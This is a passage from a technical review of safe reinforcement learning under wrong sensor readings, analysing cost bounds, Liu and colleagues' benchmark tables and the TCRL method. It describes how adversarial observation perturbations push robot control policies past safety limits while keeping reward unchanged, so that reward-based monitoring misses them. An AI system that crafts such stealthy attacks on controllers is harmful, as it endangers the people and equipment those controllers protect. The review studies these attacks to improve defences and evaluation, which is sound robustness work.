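Here $C_m$ is the largest cost of one step, and $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state on the next step. The factor $2L\epsilon$ bounds how much the error can shift the action probabilities in total. The bracket bounds the cost of a badly chosen action, which is at most $p_s C_m$ immediately plus the discounted maximum cost on every later step.

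For a unit cost, $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $p_s = 0$, the bound is $0.1 \times 99 = 9.9$, which exceeds a limit of 5 even though no action can lead directly to an unsafe state. Raising $p_s$ from 0 to 1 only moves the bound to 10, because the second term already assumes that the policy violates the constraint forever after one bad action. Liu and colleagues read the $p_s$ term as a reason to keep away from unsafe states, which is sensible advice but has little support from the formula at this discount. If the policy's expected cost from every possible next state were at most 5, the same derivation would give a bound of about 0.5.

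For a run in which every reading may be wrong, write $B$ for the one-step bound in the state where $p_s$ is highest. The total cost then satisfies

$$J_c(\pi\circ\nu) \le d + \frac{B}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

This episode bound applies to any policy that meets the limit on correct readings, but $L$ must now hold in every state, so the state where the policy reacts most sharply determines it. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here, acts as the run's length and multiplies the one-step damage. The second term in the brackets accounts for the perturbed policy drifting into states it would not otherwise visit.

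With the same numbers, the bound on the added cost is $9.9 \times 100 \times 20.8$, or about 20,600. A policy that violates the constraint on every step has a discounted cost of only 100, so the bound gives no information. The proof supports a 2 in place of the 4 in the printed formula, but that correction only reduces the bound to about 10,800.

If $p_s$ and $d$ are both zero, the episode bound falls below the trivial maximum of 100 once $L\epsilon < (1-\gamma)/(4\gamma)$. This threshold is about 0.0025 at a discount of 0.99, and half that at 0.995, the value Liu and colleagues used in training. Their policies draw each action from a normal distribution whose mean comes from a neural network. For one such action, the total variation distance is roughly 0.4 times the shift in the mean divided by the standard deviation. Keeping $L\epsilon$ below 0.0025 therefore requires that no error within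 the budget shift the mean by more than about 0.6% of the standard deviation, and few useful controllers react so little. If the developer removes the random noise after training, any change in the action gives a total variation distance of 1, and no finite $L$ exists unless the action stays constant.

Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because it reduces to $d$ when $L$ or $\epsilon$ goes to zero. That shows only that it is exact when errors have no effect. A simple argument gives a sharper one. Picture two copies of a run, one with correct and one with wrong readings, whose random choices agree as often as possible. As long as both copies are in the same state, they choose different actions with probability at most $L\epsilon$ per step, here 5%. Until they first differ, their costs are identical. Counting every step from then on as a violation limits the added cost to

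$$\frac{L\epsilon\, C_m}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma L\epsilon)} \approx 84.$$

This is always below 100 but still far too high to certify a policy with a limit of 5. Keeping the added cost under 5 would require $L\epsilon$ of about 0.0005. The formulas correctly depend on smoothness, the size of the error and the length of the run, which are the quantities that matter. But an upper bound may be far above the real damage, so the formulas cannot show that a policy is vulnerable. Only experiments can show that, and those by Liu and colleagues found large increases in cost.

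### When the edge result applies

The theorem allows the optimal policy to randomize, but many real controllers are deterministic. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that the occupancy-measure argument fails when only deterministic policies are allowed, because averaging two of them generally produces a randomized one. Suppose the car behind the truck has three deterministic options: stay behind, overtake, or pull out for five steps and drop back. Pulling out and dropping back costs 5 and earns perhaps 95, less than staying behind. The best feasible option is to stay behind at zero cost, which leaves the whole limit unused even though overtaking would earn more.

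A policy whose cost is exactly at the limit can earn less than one below it, as pulling out and dropping back does in the example. Liu and colleagues don't account for this when they suggest that the enlarged policy class is usually unnecessary. They reason that the achievable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set, so some policy has a cost exactly at the limit. Fan, Zhu and colleagues state a more reliable condition for neural networks. The edge result carries over if the network can represent a policy that earns as much as the best feasible policy of any kind.

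Training may not find the best safe policy. Liu and colleagues set the cost limit at 5 for all six tasks, but on correct readings their trained PPO-Lagrangian policies came near it on only two, with average costs of 4.47 and 4.55. On the other four the averages were 0, 0.16, 1.30 and 1.32. Wrong readings still raised the cost on all six, including the one where it had been 0. This fits the speed example better than the theorem, because a policy can incur no cost and still operate just below a speed threshold.

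Better algorithms may bring trained policies closer to the constraint limit, where the best policy lies in theory. Fan, Zhu and colleagues prove that if a small change to the policy raises reward and cost together, a policy below its cost limit can gain reward by using some of the remaining allowance. Their training method pushes the cost towards the limit from either side. On one simulated navigation task it stayed near the limit and earned the most reward, while two competing methods settled well below the limit. They did not test perturbed observations, so it is unclear whether the extra reward comes with more fragile behaviour. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) assumes for its proofs that the optimal policy lies strictly inside the limit, but allows it to be arbitrarily close, so the assumption guarantees no useful margin.

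Some problems are not tempting. If the robot's motors cannot take it past 1.3, a speed limit of 1.5 rules out nothing, and ordinary reinforcement learning finds the best policy without any cost signal. The same is true when no policy can reach the cost limit. Liu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this that compares the limit with the largest single-step cost, $C_m$. Since the limit applies to a discounted sum of costs, the comparison should be with $C_m/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times larger at a discount of 0.99.

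A policy can be vulnerable even when the problem has no tempting policies. Suppose the reward is highest at a speed of 1.49 and falls off on both sides. The policy with the most reward then has zero cost, so no policy is tempting, but the sensor that reads 0.05 too low still causes 300 violations. Temptation explains why training so often leads a policy close to a threshold, but rewards that create no tempting policies can lead it there too.

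### A limit of zero

If any violation is unacceptable, the designer sets $d = 0$. Costs are never negative, so every feasible policy then has a cost of zero. The equality $J_c(\pi^*) = d$ still holds, but it no longer distinguishes the best policy from one that never moves.

A zero limit also removes a condition on which the theory behind Lagrangian training usually relies. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that optimizing over the multiplier gives the same best reward as the constrained problem, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit. No policy can do this when the limit is zero, because costs cannot be negative. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) shows that, on its own scale for rewards, the best multiplier is at most one divided by the margin by which some policy can stay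 inside the limit. This bound is 10 for a margin of 0.1 and 100 for a margin of 0.01, and with no margin there is no bound. In PPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier falls only when the measured cost is under the limit, so with a limit of zero it can never fall.

Designers can instead impose the constraint separately in every state, so that a safe stretch of road can no longer offset a violation elsewhere. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this requires a multiplier for each state, which a neural network has to approximate, and that the standard update makes such a network oscillate severely.

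Under a strict constraint, the edge lies between states from which the policy can stay safe and states from which it cannot. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the states that satisfy the constraint now from the smaller set in which the policy will keep satisfying it. A car at 15 metres per second that can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared needs 15 metres to stop. At 14 metres from an obstacle, it has not hit anything but can no longer avoid a collision by braking. A policy rewarded for speed learns to brake late, perhaps at 15.5 metres. If its distance reading is one metre too long, it starts braking at 14.5 metres, which is too late to stop, even though the recorded cost is still zero.

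## Why reward does not reveal a loss of safety

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, wrong sensor readings often left the reward unchanged or raised it while the safety cost climbed far above the limit. An operator therefore may not see performance fall when a policy becomes unsafe. Liu and colleagues point out that task performance is easier to monitor because sensors track speed, acceleration and distance to the goal continuously, whereas a safety signal may show nothing until a collision.

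### Added cost and preserved reward

Liu and colleagues score a perturbation $\nu$ by what it does to cost and to reward:

$$J_E(\nu,\pi) = J_c(\pi\circ\nu) - J_c(\pi), \qquad J_S(\nu,\pi) = J_r(\pi\circ\nu) - J_r(\pi).$$

A perturbation's effectiveness, $J_E$, is the expected cost that the wrong readings add. Its reward stealthiness, $J_S$, is the expected reward that they add. A perturbation is effective if $J_E > 0$. It is stealthy if $J_S \ge 0$, meaning the policy earns at least as much reward as it would with correct readings. These terms come from research on attacks, but a faulty sensor can also meet both conditions.

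Neither measure refers to the cost limit. If the limit is 5 and wrong readings raise the average cost from 0.2 to 3.7, the perturbation counts as effective even though the policy is still within its limit. A claim about safety should therefore include the cost itself as well as the increase.

An attack that increases reward by any amount also counts as stealthy. Liu and colleagues defend this with the example of an autonomous car, whose operator will investigate if it arrives late but has no obvious threshold for arriving suspiciously early. Treating every loss of reward as detectable is less realistic, since no operator would notice a loss of half a percent. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) allows a loss of up to $\eta_R$ by requiring only that $J_S \ge -\eta_R$, but sets $\eta_R$ to zero in its experiments.

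### Four ways to choose the wrong reading

Liu and colleagues compared perturbations that stay within the same budget but differ in how the false reading $\tilde s$ is chosen from those the budget allows around the true state $s$.

- The action-difference perturbation maximizes $D_{KL}[\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)]$, a measure of how far the policy's action distribution moves. Zhang and colleagues had used it against ordinary reinforcement learning.
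- The risky-state version does the same, but only where the expected future cost is high, roughly the top tenth of states. Elsewhere the readings stay correct.
- The maximum-cost perturbation maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)}[Q_c^\pi(s,a)]$, where $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the total cost to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- The maximum-reward perturbation maximizes the same expression with expected reward, $Q_r^\pi$, in place of cost.

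The action-difference objective does not depend on the direction in which the action shifts. The policies in these experiments draw actions from a normal distribution whose variance does not depend on the observation, so the divergence reduces to $\sum_i (\Delta\mu_i)^2/(2\sigma_i^2)$, where $\Delta\mu_i$ is the shift in the mean of action component $i$. Squaring removes the sign, so a shift toward harder braking scores the same as an equal shift toward harder acceleration.

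Maximizing reward can cause harm, even though it is also the aim of training. As the previous section explained, any policy that earns more than the best safe policy must break the constraint.

The last two perturbations only approximate what their names describe. $Q_c^\pi$ and $Q_r^\pi$ are defined as if readings were correct from the next step onward, but in the experiment the readings are wrong at every step. Both functions are also estimated by neural networks. The measured costs are therefore lower bounds on the cost that the worst errors within the budget could cause.

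### Why less reward can mean less danger

In ordinary reinforcement learning, reward is the only measure of a policy's performance, so the natural test of robustness is how far a perturbation can lower it. When a robot must also obey a speed limit, a drop in reward can accompany safer behavior. Perturbed observations that slow the robot down lower its reward but also keep it under the limit.

Liu and colleagues tested a perturbation built to minimize reward on four robot-task pairs, using policies trained without any protection against wrong readings. It cut reward by 12% for a car and by 24% to 57% for the other three pairs. The average costs were 0, 0, 0.03 and 1.17, against a limit of 5, and none was higher than with correct readings. An alarm set to go off at a 10% loss of reward would have sounded in all four cases, although the robot was no less safe than before in any of them.

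The action-difference perturbation can have the same protective effect. In the Circle task, a robot earns reward for moving clockwise around a circle, and earns the most when it is exactly on the circle. The permitted region is narrower than the circle, so a robot that follows the full circle crosses the boundary on each side. With a car, the action-difference perturbation reduced reward by 59% and produced an average cost of 4.9, compared with 29.6 for random noise of the same size. Videos from Liu and colleagues show the car driving badly but staying inside the region. When they perturbed only the risky states, reward fell by 9% and the cost rose to 21.9. Constant interference probably stops the car from driving well enough to get near the boundary.

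Even with an average cost of 4.9, some runs were dangerous. The standard deviation was 24, as it would be if one run in 25 had a cost of about 120 and the rest had a cost of zero.

However, restricting the perturbation to risky states did not always make it more harmful. In the task where a drone flies towards a distant target, the unrestricted version caused a cost of 48.3 and the restricted version 1.8. Liu and colleagues describe the restricted version as more effective, but for undefended policies this holds on only three of six tasks, and on one of those by a negligible margin. Neither objective accounts for whether the changed action leads towards a violation.

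### Undefended policies in the 2022 tests

The main experiment used Bullet-Safety-Gym, an open-source simulator, with a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant", each on the Run and Circle tasks. Liu and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian five times per task, with different random seeds, and evaluated each policy over 50 runs. The budget was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant. The table gives the mean cost and, in brackets, the change in mean reward relative to runs with correct readings.

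| Task (steps per run) | Correct readings | Random noise | Action difference | Same, risky states only | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run (200) | 0.2 | 16.7 (−1%) | 0.0 (−11%) | 3.7 (0%) | 184.0 (+11%) | 184.1 (+11%) |
| Drone-Run (100) | 0.0 | 20.5 (0%) | 48.3 (+1%) | 1.8 (0%) | 79.0 (−2%) | 78.8 (+4%) |
| Ant-Run (200) | 1.3 | 2.2 (0%) | 7.1 (−2%) | 2.5 (0%) | 65.6 (−1%) | 120.7 (+2%) |
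| Car-Circle (300) | 1.3 | 29.6 (−10%) | 4.9 (−59%) | 21.9 (−9%) | 38.6 (−44%) | 89.2 (−34%) |
| Drone-Circle (300) | 4.6 | 14.3 (−7%) | 42.0 (−62%) | 29.0 (−10%) | 24.1 (−78%) | 20.0 (−83%) |
| Ant-Circle (300) | 4.5 | 4.9 (−1%) | 4.9 (−5%) | 5.3 (−1%) | 67.4 (0%) | 80.6 (+24%) |

The clearest case is Car-Run, where the maximum-reward perturbation raised the mean cost from 0.16 to about 184 in runs of 200 steps and the reward from 561 to 625. The standard deviation of the cost was about 0.5, so this happened in practically every run. The car broke the speed limit almost from the start, and the reward increases with speed.

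The maximum-reward perturbation produced extra reward on four of the six tasks. On Ant-Run it raised reward slightly, from 703 to 714, while the cost rose from 1.3 to 121. A monitor that flags only low reward would miss this. On Drone-Circle the cost rose from 4.6 to 20, but reward fell from 707 to 122, which any operator would have noticed. The proof that extra reward implies a violation does not cover Drone-Circle, because the perturbation produced no extra reward there.

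The random noise results deserve as much attention as the adversarial ones. Random noise pushed the cost above the limit of 5 on four tasks, although it was not chosen to cause harm, and reward never fell by more than 10%. On Drone-Run, the cost rose from 0 to 20.5 with no visible change in reward. Independent noise at every step is a crude model of a real sensor, but it is much closer to ordinary sensor error than a perturbation computed from the policy.

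The table also shows that the search did not always find the perturbation that causes the most cost. On Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle, the maximum-reward perturbation caused more cost than the supposed maximum-cost one, and on Car-Circle it caused more than twice as much. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of the learned estimates of cost and reward. The cost estimate may well be the poorer one, because a policy that rarely violates its constraint provides few examples to learn from. Liu and colleagues also combined the two objectives in different proportions for the car and found no mixture that was consistently worst.

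An alarm triggered by unusually high or low reward would catch some of these failures. On Car-Run, the reward varied by only about 1 between runs with correct readings, so a jump of 64 stands out. The alarm would not help on Ant-Circle, where the maximum-cost perturbation moved the mean reward from 186.7 to 185.9, a change well within the spread of about 30, while the cost rose from 4.5 to 67.

### Other algorithms and later tests

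Liu and colleagues repeated the test on the two car tasks with three other safe RL algorithms. FOCOPS, which like PPO learns only from fresh data, had zero cost on both tasks with correct readings. The maximum-reward perturbation raised its cost to 25 on Car-Run and 49 on Car-Circle, and its reward by 6% and 26%. CVPO, which reuses old data, had a cost of 0.02 on each task with correct readings. The maximum-cost perturbation raised this to 23 on Car-Run and 98 on Car-Circle.

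The third algorithm, SAC-Lagrangian, rewards the policy for keeping its actions random, but stronger randomization did not protect it against perturbed readings. On Car-Run, the maximum-cost perturbation caused a cost of 168 at the highest of four randomization settings and 42 at the lowest. Part of the difference may come from speed, since the policies at the highest setting also earned about 25% more reward with correct readings and probably drove closer to the limit.

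Zhu and colleagues found the same combination of higher reward and higher cost in 2026, in teams of six cooperating controllers that turn an object in simulated robot hands. They trained the teams with four safe multi-agent algorithms and perturbed the readings of one, two or three controllers. The maximum-reward perturbation raised the mean reward in all twelve combinations of algorithm and number of perturbed controllers, and the mean cost in eleven. With the widely used MAPPO-Lagrangian algorithm and three perturbed controllers, it raised the reward from 619 to 641 and the cost from 0 to 9.4. The maximum-cost perturbation raised the cost to 18.6 and left the reward within 1% of its original value.

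The conflict also arises in grid control. The benchmark *PowerZooJax* (2026) rewards low energy losses, but reducing losses often pushes voltages towards the edge of their permitted band.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that operators should monitor safety signals as well as task performance, for instance by comparing a policy's predicted cost with its actual cost. On a real robot, the actual cost may be measured with the faulty sensor, so the monitor needs an independent measurement, as does the grid dispatcher described earlier.

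### When total cost misleads as well

Total cost per run is a workable alternative to reward when all runs have the same length. Many simulators, however, stop a run early, usually because the robot has crashed or lost control, and no cost is added after that. At a cost of 1 per violation, a drone that violates its constraint on 10% of 300 steps has a total cost of 30. A drone that violates it on half its steps and crashes after 40 has a total of 20 and looks safer.

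Fan and colleagues tested an undefended policy, released by Liu and colleagues, in DroneCircle. As the perturbation budget grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The total cost rose from 27 at a budget of 0.01 to 55 at 0.05, then fell to 43 at 0.10, which makes the drone appear to recover as its readings get worse. At 0.264 violations per step, a full run of 300 steps would have cost about 79.

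The fall in total cost also shows that the search missed the worst case. Every perturbation allowed at a budget of 0.05 is still allowed at 0.10, so the true maximum cannot decrease.

Short runs probably also explain the odd Drone-Circle row in the 2022 table, where the two perturbations designed to do the most damage produced less cost than the action-difference version but caused the largest losses of reward. Cost and reward are both summed over steps, so a short run reduces both totals. Liu and colleagues did not report run lengths or early endings, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

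The distortion can occur even when the readings are correct. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) compared TRPO-Lagrangian with another algorithm during the training of a one-legged robot with a speed limit, on a task where runs could end early. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lower total cost in the first third of training, but its runs were much shorter. It was clearly the less safe of the two when measured by the longest unbroken streak of violations divided by the length of the run.

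Fan and colleagues correct for run length by dividing all violations by all steps driven, $\sum_i C_i / \sum_i T_i$, where $C_i$ and $T_i$ are the cost and length of run $i$. This rate can understate failures that end a run early, because short runs contribute few steps. Suppose nine runs finish 300 steps without a violation, and the tenth run is in violation for all 20 of its steps and ends in a crash. The rate is 20 out of 2,720, or 0.7%, although one run in ten crashed.

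The cost used to measure safety may not include crashes. In the same study's simulated driving task, it measured only speeding. Collisions and leaving the road ended the run without adding to the cost, so a car that crashed immediately would have had a perfect safety score.

### What an evaluation should report

Fan and colleagues recommend reporting cost, reward, the per-step violation rate and the rate of early termination together. Cost and reward should be absolute values, with and without perturbation, so that readers can compare the cost with its limit and see whether the robot still does its job. A robot that never moves has zero cost, so when Liu and colleagues ranked policies by safety, they excluded those that earned less than 30% of the undefended policy's reward. Reports should also give the reason for each early termination, since a run can end early because the robot fell over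 or because it reached the goal.

A mean can hide the worst runs, so an evaluation should also show individual runs. Tetteh and Fleming plot how cost builds up within each of 40 runs and highlight the worst four. On their navigation tasks, the worst runs accumulated violations over a large part of their length, so a small correction would not have removed them. Such a plot would also show whether a perturbed policy fails slightly in every run or badly in a few.

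The budget also needs units. Fan and colleagues state their budget in the raw units of each observation, before any rescaling inside the policy. For a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second, it would be useful to state that the speed reading may be off by 0.05 metres per second, about 3% of the limit. An engineer can compare that figure with a sensor's data sheet.

Testing a single budget is risky because measured harm does not always grow with the size of the error. In Zhu and colleagues' robot-hand experiments, when two or three controllers had wrong readings, the perturbations they designed for teams did the most damage at a budget of about 0.06 and less at larger budgets.

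The result also depends on how the researchers searched for harmful errors. On Car-Run at a budget of 0.05, Liu and colleagues used the policy's own networks in their search and produced a cost of 184. Fan and colleagues, who had no access to those networks, reached a cost of 1.9 at the same nominal budget on a policy from the same set. An evaluation should therefore state what information the search used and include random noise for comparison.

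## Errors that persist or grow from one step to the next

Liu and colleagues chose each false reading without regard to the error at the previous step, but real faults usually last. If a knock turns a car's camera by one degree, the software misplaces everything 50 metres ahead by about 0.9 metres, to the same side in every frame. A drifting sensor gets slowly worse. A stuck meter repeats its last value, so its error grows as the true value moves away. Delay has a similar effect. A position reading that is 0.2 seconds old always puts a car travelling at 20 metres per second 4 metres behind its true position. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) notes that outdated measurements can cause constraint violations even when ordinary performance is acceptable.

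Persistent faults can also be large. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), a test suite for prediction models, takes its constant biases from the aerospace literature, where they range from 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value. Tests of control policies rarely include such faults. *MEMBOT* (2025), which concerns robots whose sensors cut out, notes that most earlier work uses synthetic noise and does not model lasting outages. The grid tests by Tjhay and colleagues, which include half-hour meter faults, are an exception.

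### Why a small bias can do more harm than larger noise

The robot in the earlier speed example has a speed limit of 1.5 and may exceed it on an average of 5 steps per 300-step run. Suppose that at each step it corrects a tenth of the gap between its measured speed and a target of 1.485. In the first case, each reading has an independent random error of up to 0.05 in either direction. One error changes the speed by at most 0.005, and the next is as likely to push it back as to push it further. The true speed therefore varies with a standard deviation of only 0.007, and the robot exceeds the limit on about 3 steps per run, which the constraint allows.

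Suppose that instead of noise, the sensor has a smaller but constant error and always reads 0.02 too low. The speed then climbs towards 1.505, and the robot is above the limit from the fourteenth step to the end of the run.

Noise averages out here only because the robot responds slowly. If it corrected the whole gap at every step, each error would pass directly into its speed, and the same noise would cause about 105 violations per run. This may partly explain why policies exceeded the limit under random noise in four of Liu and colleagues' six tasks.

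Measuring again does not remove a bias either. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) tests a safety check that combines repeated scans and assumes that their errors are independent. With independent noise of standard deviation 1.5, the robot had no collisions in 54 scenarios, though it left 14 missions unfinished. The second test lowered the standard deviation to 1.2 but gave each map cell a persistent bias, with a correlation of 0.5. The robot then finished no missions. The check stopped it in 52 scenarios, and planning failed in the other two. A reference method with a fixed number of scans finished 30 missions but collided in seven.

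The difference arises because averaging reduces only the errors that are independent between scans. Averaging ten independent scans reduces a standard deviation of 1.5 to about 0.47. If half of the variance is common to all scans of a cell, averaging cannot reduce a standard deviation of 1.2 below about 0.85, however many scans are used.

### Tying each error to the last

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, proposed a way to include persistence in the search for harmful errors. They objected that the usual budget lets an adversary blow the wind hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next, and that guarding against this makes a policy too cautious. Their rule adds a second bound. If $p_t$ is the error at step $t$, it must satisfy $\|p_t\| \le \epsilon$ as before and also

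$$\|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar\epsilon.$$

In most of the experiments, $\bar\epsilon$ was a fifth of $\epsilon$. The second bound has no effect once $\bar\epsilon$ reaches $2\epsilon$, because two errors of size at most $\epsilon$ can't differ by more than $2\epsilon$.

A rule that couples observation errors across steps only removes options from the adversary. If the policy is fixed and reacts only to the current reading, the adversary also gains nothing by remembering its earlier errors. The true worst case under the rule is therefore never more harmful than the true worst case without it. If a coupled perturbation does more damage in an experiment, the search without the rule failed to find the worst case.

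Against one existing defence, Liang and colleagues' attack did the most damage at an $\bar\epsilon$ of about 0.02 and less as they relaxed this limit, probably because a narrower search is easier. Their training method earned 45% more reward than the strongest competitor under coupled perturbations. The tests used five simulated walking tasks without a safety cost, so they do not show whether the method prevents constraint violations.

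### The perturbation rule in TCRL

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, brought coupled perturbations to safe RL. Their motivating cases are errors that build up, such as glare that gradually saturates a car's camera, or a warehouse robot's position estimate that slides further and further to one side. They let the allowed change grow with the errors themselves:

$$\bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\|p_{t-1}\|, \qquad \|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \bar\epsilon_t,$$

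where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The allowance can never shrink, so the rule gets weaker as a run goes on.

With a budget of 0.05, a starting allowance of 0.01 and $\alpha = 0.1$, each full-size error adds 0.005 to the allowance, which reaches 0.10 after 18 steps. Two errors within the budget can differ by at most 0.10 in any observed quantity, so from then on the error can jump from one extreme to the other at every step, as if there were no rule. Liu and colleagues' car tasks lasted 200 and 300 steps, so the rule would limit the error for less than a tenth of a run. If the starting allowance is a fifth of the budget and the errors are full-size, the rule has an effect for $1.8/\alpha$ steps whatever the budget, or 180 steps when $\alpha$ is 0.01.

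The permitted jump grows, but the error itself need not grow or keep its direction, even while the rule binds. A fixed, small limit on change would describe a drifting sensor much better.

The search in the appendix instead keeps each false reading within $\bar\epsilon_t$ of the true state, which limits the error itself, not its change from the previous step. With the same numbers, the largest allowed error grows by 10% per step and reaches the budget of 0.05 after 17 steps. This is closer to a real drift, but the error would then exceed the budget without a separate cap.

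### Estimating the worst cost

TCRL trains the policy against an estimate of the highest cost that wrong readings could cause, without training an attacker. The estimate starts from the set $\Omega(s,\pi)$ of actions that the policy might take in state $s$ if the reading were anywhere within the budget. Suppose the robot above is travelling at 1.48. Its reading may lie between 1.43 and 1.53, so its correction may lie anywhere between slowing by 0.0045 and speeding up by 0.0055. If the policy is a neural network, TCRL works through the layers one at a time to compute upper and lower bounds on the output. The resulting range is cautious because it can include actions that no permitted reading would trigger.

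A second network then learns the long-run cost under the assumption that the most costly of these actions follows at every step:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'\in\Omega(s',\pi)} Q_c(s',a')\right].$$

The largest value of $Q_c$ over the current set of actions has to stay under the cost limit, and a PPO-Lagrangian multiplier enforces this.

The equation does not link one error to the next. $\Omega$ contains the response to every reading within the full budget, and $Q_c$ cannot apply a rule linking successive errors because it does not take the previous error as an input. The estimate covers drifting errors only because it covers all errors within the budget.

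Xu and colleagues also print the training target with a minimum over $\Omega$ in place of the maximum. In the speed example, the maximum would select the action that speeds up towards the limit, while the minimum would select the one that slows down. A network trained on the printed target would learn the cost of a run in which every later error helps. Since the last step still takes a maximum over the current action, the constraint would guard against one harmful reading followed by helpful ones.

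The minimum does not look like a single slip, because it also appears in the three-page abstract that Xu and colleagues published at the AAMAS 2026 conference and in the convergence proof in the appendix of the longer version. There, they call the result a lower bound on the worst-case cost, but a maximum over a set that is too large would give an upper bound. They may have carried the minimum over from robust methods for reward, where the worst case is the smallest value. The proof works for either operation, so only their code can show which one the experiments used.

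### Two constraints on the reward sequence

Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker can learn the reward function from past rewards, so they also try to make the rewards harder to predict by adding two constraints. The first caps the average correlation between rewards at nearby steps within a time window. The second caps how much the entropy of the rewards in the window may change from one step to the next, where entropy measures how evenly the rewards are spread across bins. If 20 rewards all fall into one bin and the next reward, which replaces the oldest, falls into another, the entropy rises from 0 to about 0.20. Each constraint has its own multiplier in the training objective.

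The argument for these constraints does not match the experiments. The tested perturbation uses the policy's own estimates of reward and cost and does not learn from the sequence of rewards. Robots also move gradually, so rewards at neighbouring steps are correlated even when every reading is correct. The first constraint may therefore penalize ordinary smooth motion.

When Xu and colleagues removed the constraints, reward under coupled perturbations fell by between 51 and 155 points, depending on the task, but the effect on safety was unclear. The average cost fell to zero on two tasks and rose on the other two, from 1.56 to 2.73 and from 2.38 to 2.46. Removing the worst-cost estimate instead raised the cost on all four tasks, for example from 0.18 to 20.5 on Car-Run, so the estimate seems to reduce violations, whatever the code computes.

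### What the four-task results support

The tests used a ball and a car on the Circle and Run tasks, with 10 random seeds and 50 runs each. Xu and colleagues compared TCRL with an undefended PPO-Lagrangian policy, a policy trained on random noise, and one trained on maximum-cost perturbations. Their coupled perturbation is designed to lower reward and raise cost at the same time, with less weight on cost. The table gives the mean cost under this perturbation, followed by the cost under the ordinary maximum-cost perturbation.

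| Task | Undefended | Trained on noise | Trained on maximum cost | TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 / 76.4 | 72.8 / 65.3 | 25.3 / 8.6 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 / 10.6 | 140.4 / 141.4 | 29.3 / 4.6 | 1.6 / 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 / 25.6 | 38.4 / 40.7 | 2.8 / 2.7 | 2.4 / 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 / 282 | 34.5 / 58.6 | 0.36 / 0.44 | 0.18 / 0.72 |

The main result reported for TCRL is a reduction in cost of up to 190.77 times. That figure comes from Car-Run, where TCRL had a cost of 0.18 and the policy trained on noise had a cost of 34.5. Maximum-cost training, the stronger competitor, reached 0.36. Its difference from TCRL is less than a fifth of one violation per run, and smaller than the standard deviation of either result. On Car-Circle, even the undefended policy came close to TCRL. TCRL does substantially better than maximum-cost training only on the two ball tasks.

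On both car tasks, the maximum-cost perturbation did about nine times as much damage to the undefended policy as the coupled perturbation, which Xu and colleagues call the worst case. This may be partly because the coupled perturbation emphasizes lowering reward, which did not make robots less safe in Liu and colleagues' tests. Under the maximum-cost perturbation, TCRL had a higher cost than maximum-cost training on all four tasks. If the cost limit was 5, as in Liu and colleagues' tests on the same simulator, TCRL met it on every task under the coupled perturbation but exceeded it on three of the four under the maximum-cost perturbation.

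A more serious problem is that TCRL policies earned more reward under the coupled perturbation than with correct readings on every task. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the cautious habits of a policy trained for defence. But the perturbation is supposed to reduce reward, and leaving the readings correct is always an option. On Car-Run, the reward rose from 760 to 900 while the cost rose only to 0.18, so the attack did worse by its own objective than no attack. Because the search failed this badly, the low costs are weak evidence of the policy's robustness.

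The reward of 900 is hard to believe, because the undefended car earned 882 under the maximum-cost perturbation with a cost of 282, and a car that almost never breaks the speed limit should not outperform one that breaks it for much of the run. Some standard deviations also repeat in cells that should be independent, which suggests copying errors. The conference abstract prints results only for Ball-Circle, so the results for the other three tasks appear only in the longer version. TCRL did keep its cost at exactly zero on all four tasks with correct readings, random noise and action-difference perturbations, but it was not tested with a constant bias or a stuck sensor.

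### Persistent errors in other systems

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tests lasting errors more directly. It studies a learned policy that keeps delivery drones at least 100 metres apart by adjusting their speed. The policy's developers put the penalty for getting too close in the reward, so it is not a safe RL policy in the sense of having a separate cost limit. The method used to train such policies against bad satellite positioning makes a reading wrong with probability $R$ and correct otherwise. Zongo and Wei instead shifted every reading by a fraction $R$ of the largest error, always in the direction that hides danger.

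With a largest error of 60 metres per coordinate and $R = 0.5$, the average error is 30 metres in both versions, but in the second the policy never receives a correct reading that would reveal the mistake. Two approaching drones that are 100 metres apart may appear to be 160 metres apart. Giving the policy the most dangerous positions consistent with an assumed error bound cut near-collisions by 90% without retraining. This correction requires a bound on the bias but no estimate of its direction.

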